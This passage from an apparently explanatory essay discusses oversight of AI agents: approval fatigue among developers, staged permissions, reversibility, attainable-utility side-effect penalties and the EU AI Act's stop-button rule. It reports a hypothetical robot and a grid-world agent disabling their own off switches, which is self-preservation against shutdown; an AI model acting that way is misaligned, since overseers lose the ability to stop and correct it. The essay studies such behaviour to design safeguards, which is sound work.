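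Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. This doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, because people who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. However, the difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers were also self-reported by volunteers who do not represent all developers.

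In one survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. An approval request may therefore work better if it shows people something specific to check. But supervision is tiring even when it works, and 63 per cent of respondents found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

### Dangers that nobody has recognised

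In 1964, "failsafe" devices were in fashion. They make a machine fail in a harmless way, so that a pump, for example, empties itself instead of exploding when it breaks down. Wiener agreed that they work against a particular danger that people understand, but he thought they had very little value against a danger that nobody had recognised, because such dangers "do not bear a label on their face". He wrote that failsafe devices might be necessary but were not a sufficient precaution.

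In October 2011, one of Knight Capital's trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by limiting the hours that desk's system could run, making it stop quoting prices after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons, and ten months later one of them did.

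Wiener's objection matters less if an agent pauses only before irreversible actions, as is commonly proposed. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a user would see 8 requests for every 1,000 actions and might read them. Many users want similar pauses. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Of the 21 experienced users that *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Salerno and colleagues mention a study whose 48 participants preferred to confirm actions during a task instead of only at the end. These preferences don't show how many mistakes the pauses would catch.

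Wiener's objection applies to pauses because somebody has to recognise in advance which actions are irreversible. Harmless-looking steps can also add up to something people can't undo. Knight could have afforded to reverse any one of its 4 million trades, but not all of them.

With staged permissions, an agent starts with very little access and gets more as it proves reliable. It might first read files in one folder, then edit them, and only later change a live system. This gives some protection against unknown dangers, because an agent with no network connection can't send a password to a stranger, whatever its reason for trying. But a stage provides useful evidence only if the danger can appear in it. Knight installed its new code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the trading programme that used the code did not begin until 1 August, so these stages could not reveal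 the fault.

People can also widen permissions for the wrong reasons. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A tool that gives an agent more access after twenty approvals in a row may be responding to a tired user.

Making operations reversible takes less foresight than pausing them, because people don't have to predict what will go wrong. A version history can restore a file after any kind of mistake, and a ten-minute delay on outgoing e-mail gives the sender time to change her mind. But as in the bottle factory, a remedy can fail if people discover the problem too late. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent slowly corrupts its records for 60 days before anyone notices, every backup contains corrupted records. Reversing an operation also doesn't undo its effects outside the system. A company can restore its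 own files, but it can't make a stranger forget a password or simply roll back an attack on another firm like the one on Hugging Face.

### Penalties on side effects

Another approach is to train the agent itself to avoid large changes that nobody asked for. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli propose giving the agent several auxiliary goals besides its task. The agent does not pursue these goals, but it loses reward for any action that changes how well it could achieve them. In state s, the reward for an action a becomes

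R(s, a) − (λ/C) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ is how much the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. C is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over the auxiliary goals, which puts the penalty on a sensible scale, and λ sets how strict the penalty is.

For example, the coffee robot from the shutdown problem expected 0.9 points if it left its off switch alone and 0.98 if it disabled the switch. Suppose it has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 points if it keeps running. If the robot does nothing, it has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off, so each goal is worth 9. Disabling the switch raises each to 10. With λ = 1, the penalty is (1 + 1)/18, or about 0.11. This reduces the value of disabling the switch to 0.87, so the robot leaves it alone. If λ is below about 0.72, the penalty is too small and the robot disables the switch.

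The vertical bars in the formula are essential because they make the penalty apply to gaining abilities as well as losing them. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the robot from disabling its switch.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. An agent with an ordinary reward pushed a crate into a corner, where nobody could get it out, and disabled its own off switch. The agent with the penalty did neither, even when its auxiliary goals were random. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Given a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

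This design comes closer than the others to answering Wiener, because nobody has to list the possible harms. But it protects people only from harms that change what the agent could achieve. If a cleaning robot uses a solvent that slowly makes people ill, its ability to reach its auxiliary goals may stay the same, in which case it receives no penalty. The agent also has to predict the effects of its actions, and it can't predict a danger that is missing from its model of the world. Bainbridge makes a similar point about training operators, since nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, and therefore suggests teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

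### Article 14 and the stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

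These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers whether people can see what the system is doing, understand it and use a working control, and partly covers whether they can undo the harm. It sets no minimum time for a person to react. Knight's technicians could presumably have disconnected the router at any point in the 45 minutes, but they had no rule for when to do it, and a stop button would not have provided one.

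The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The survey suggests awareness may not be enough, since developers who knew of problems with agents were no more careful about what they approved.

The oversight is meant to reduce risks that arise when people use a system as intended or misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. That leaves out most of the dangers Wiener had in mind. A general stop button can still help with some of them, because people can use it against a danger nobody predicted, as long as they notice it in time.
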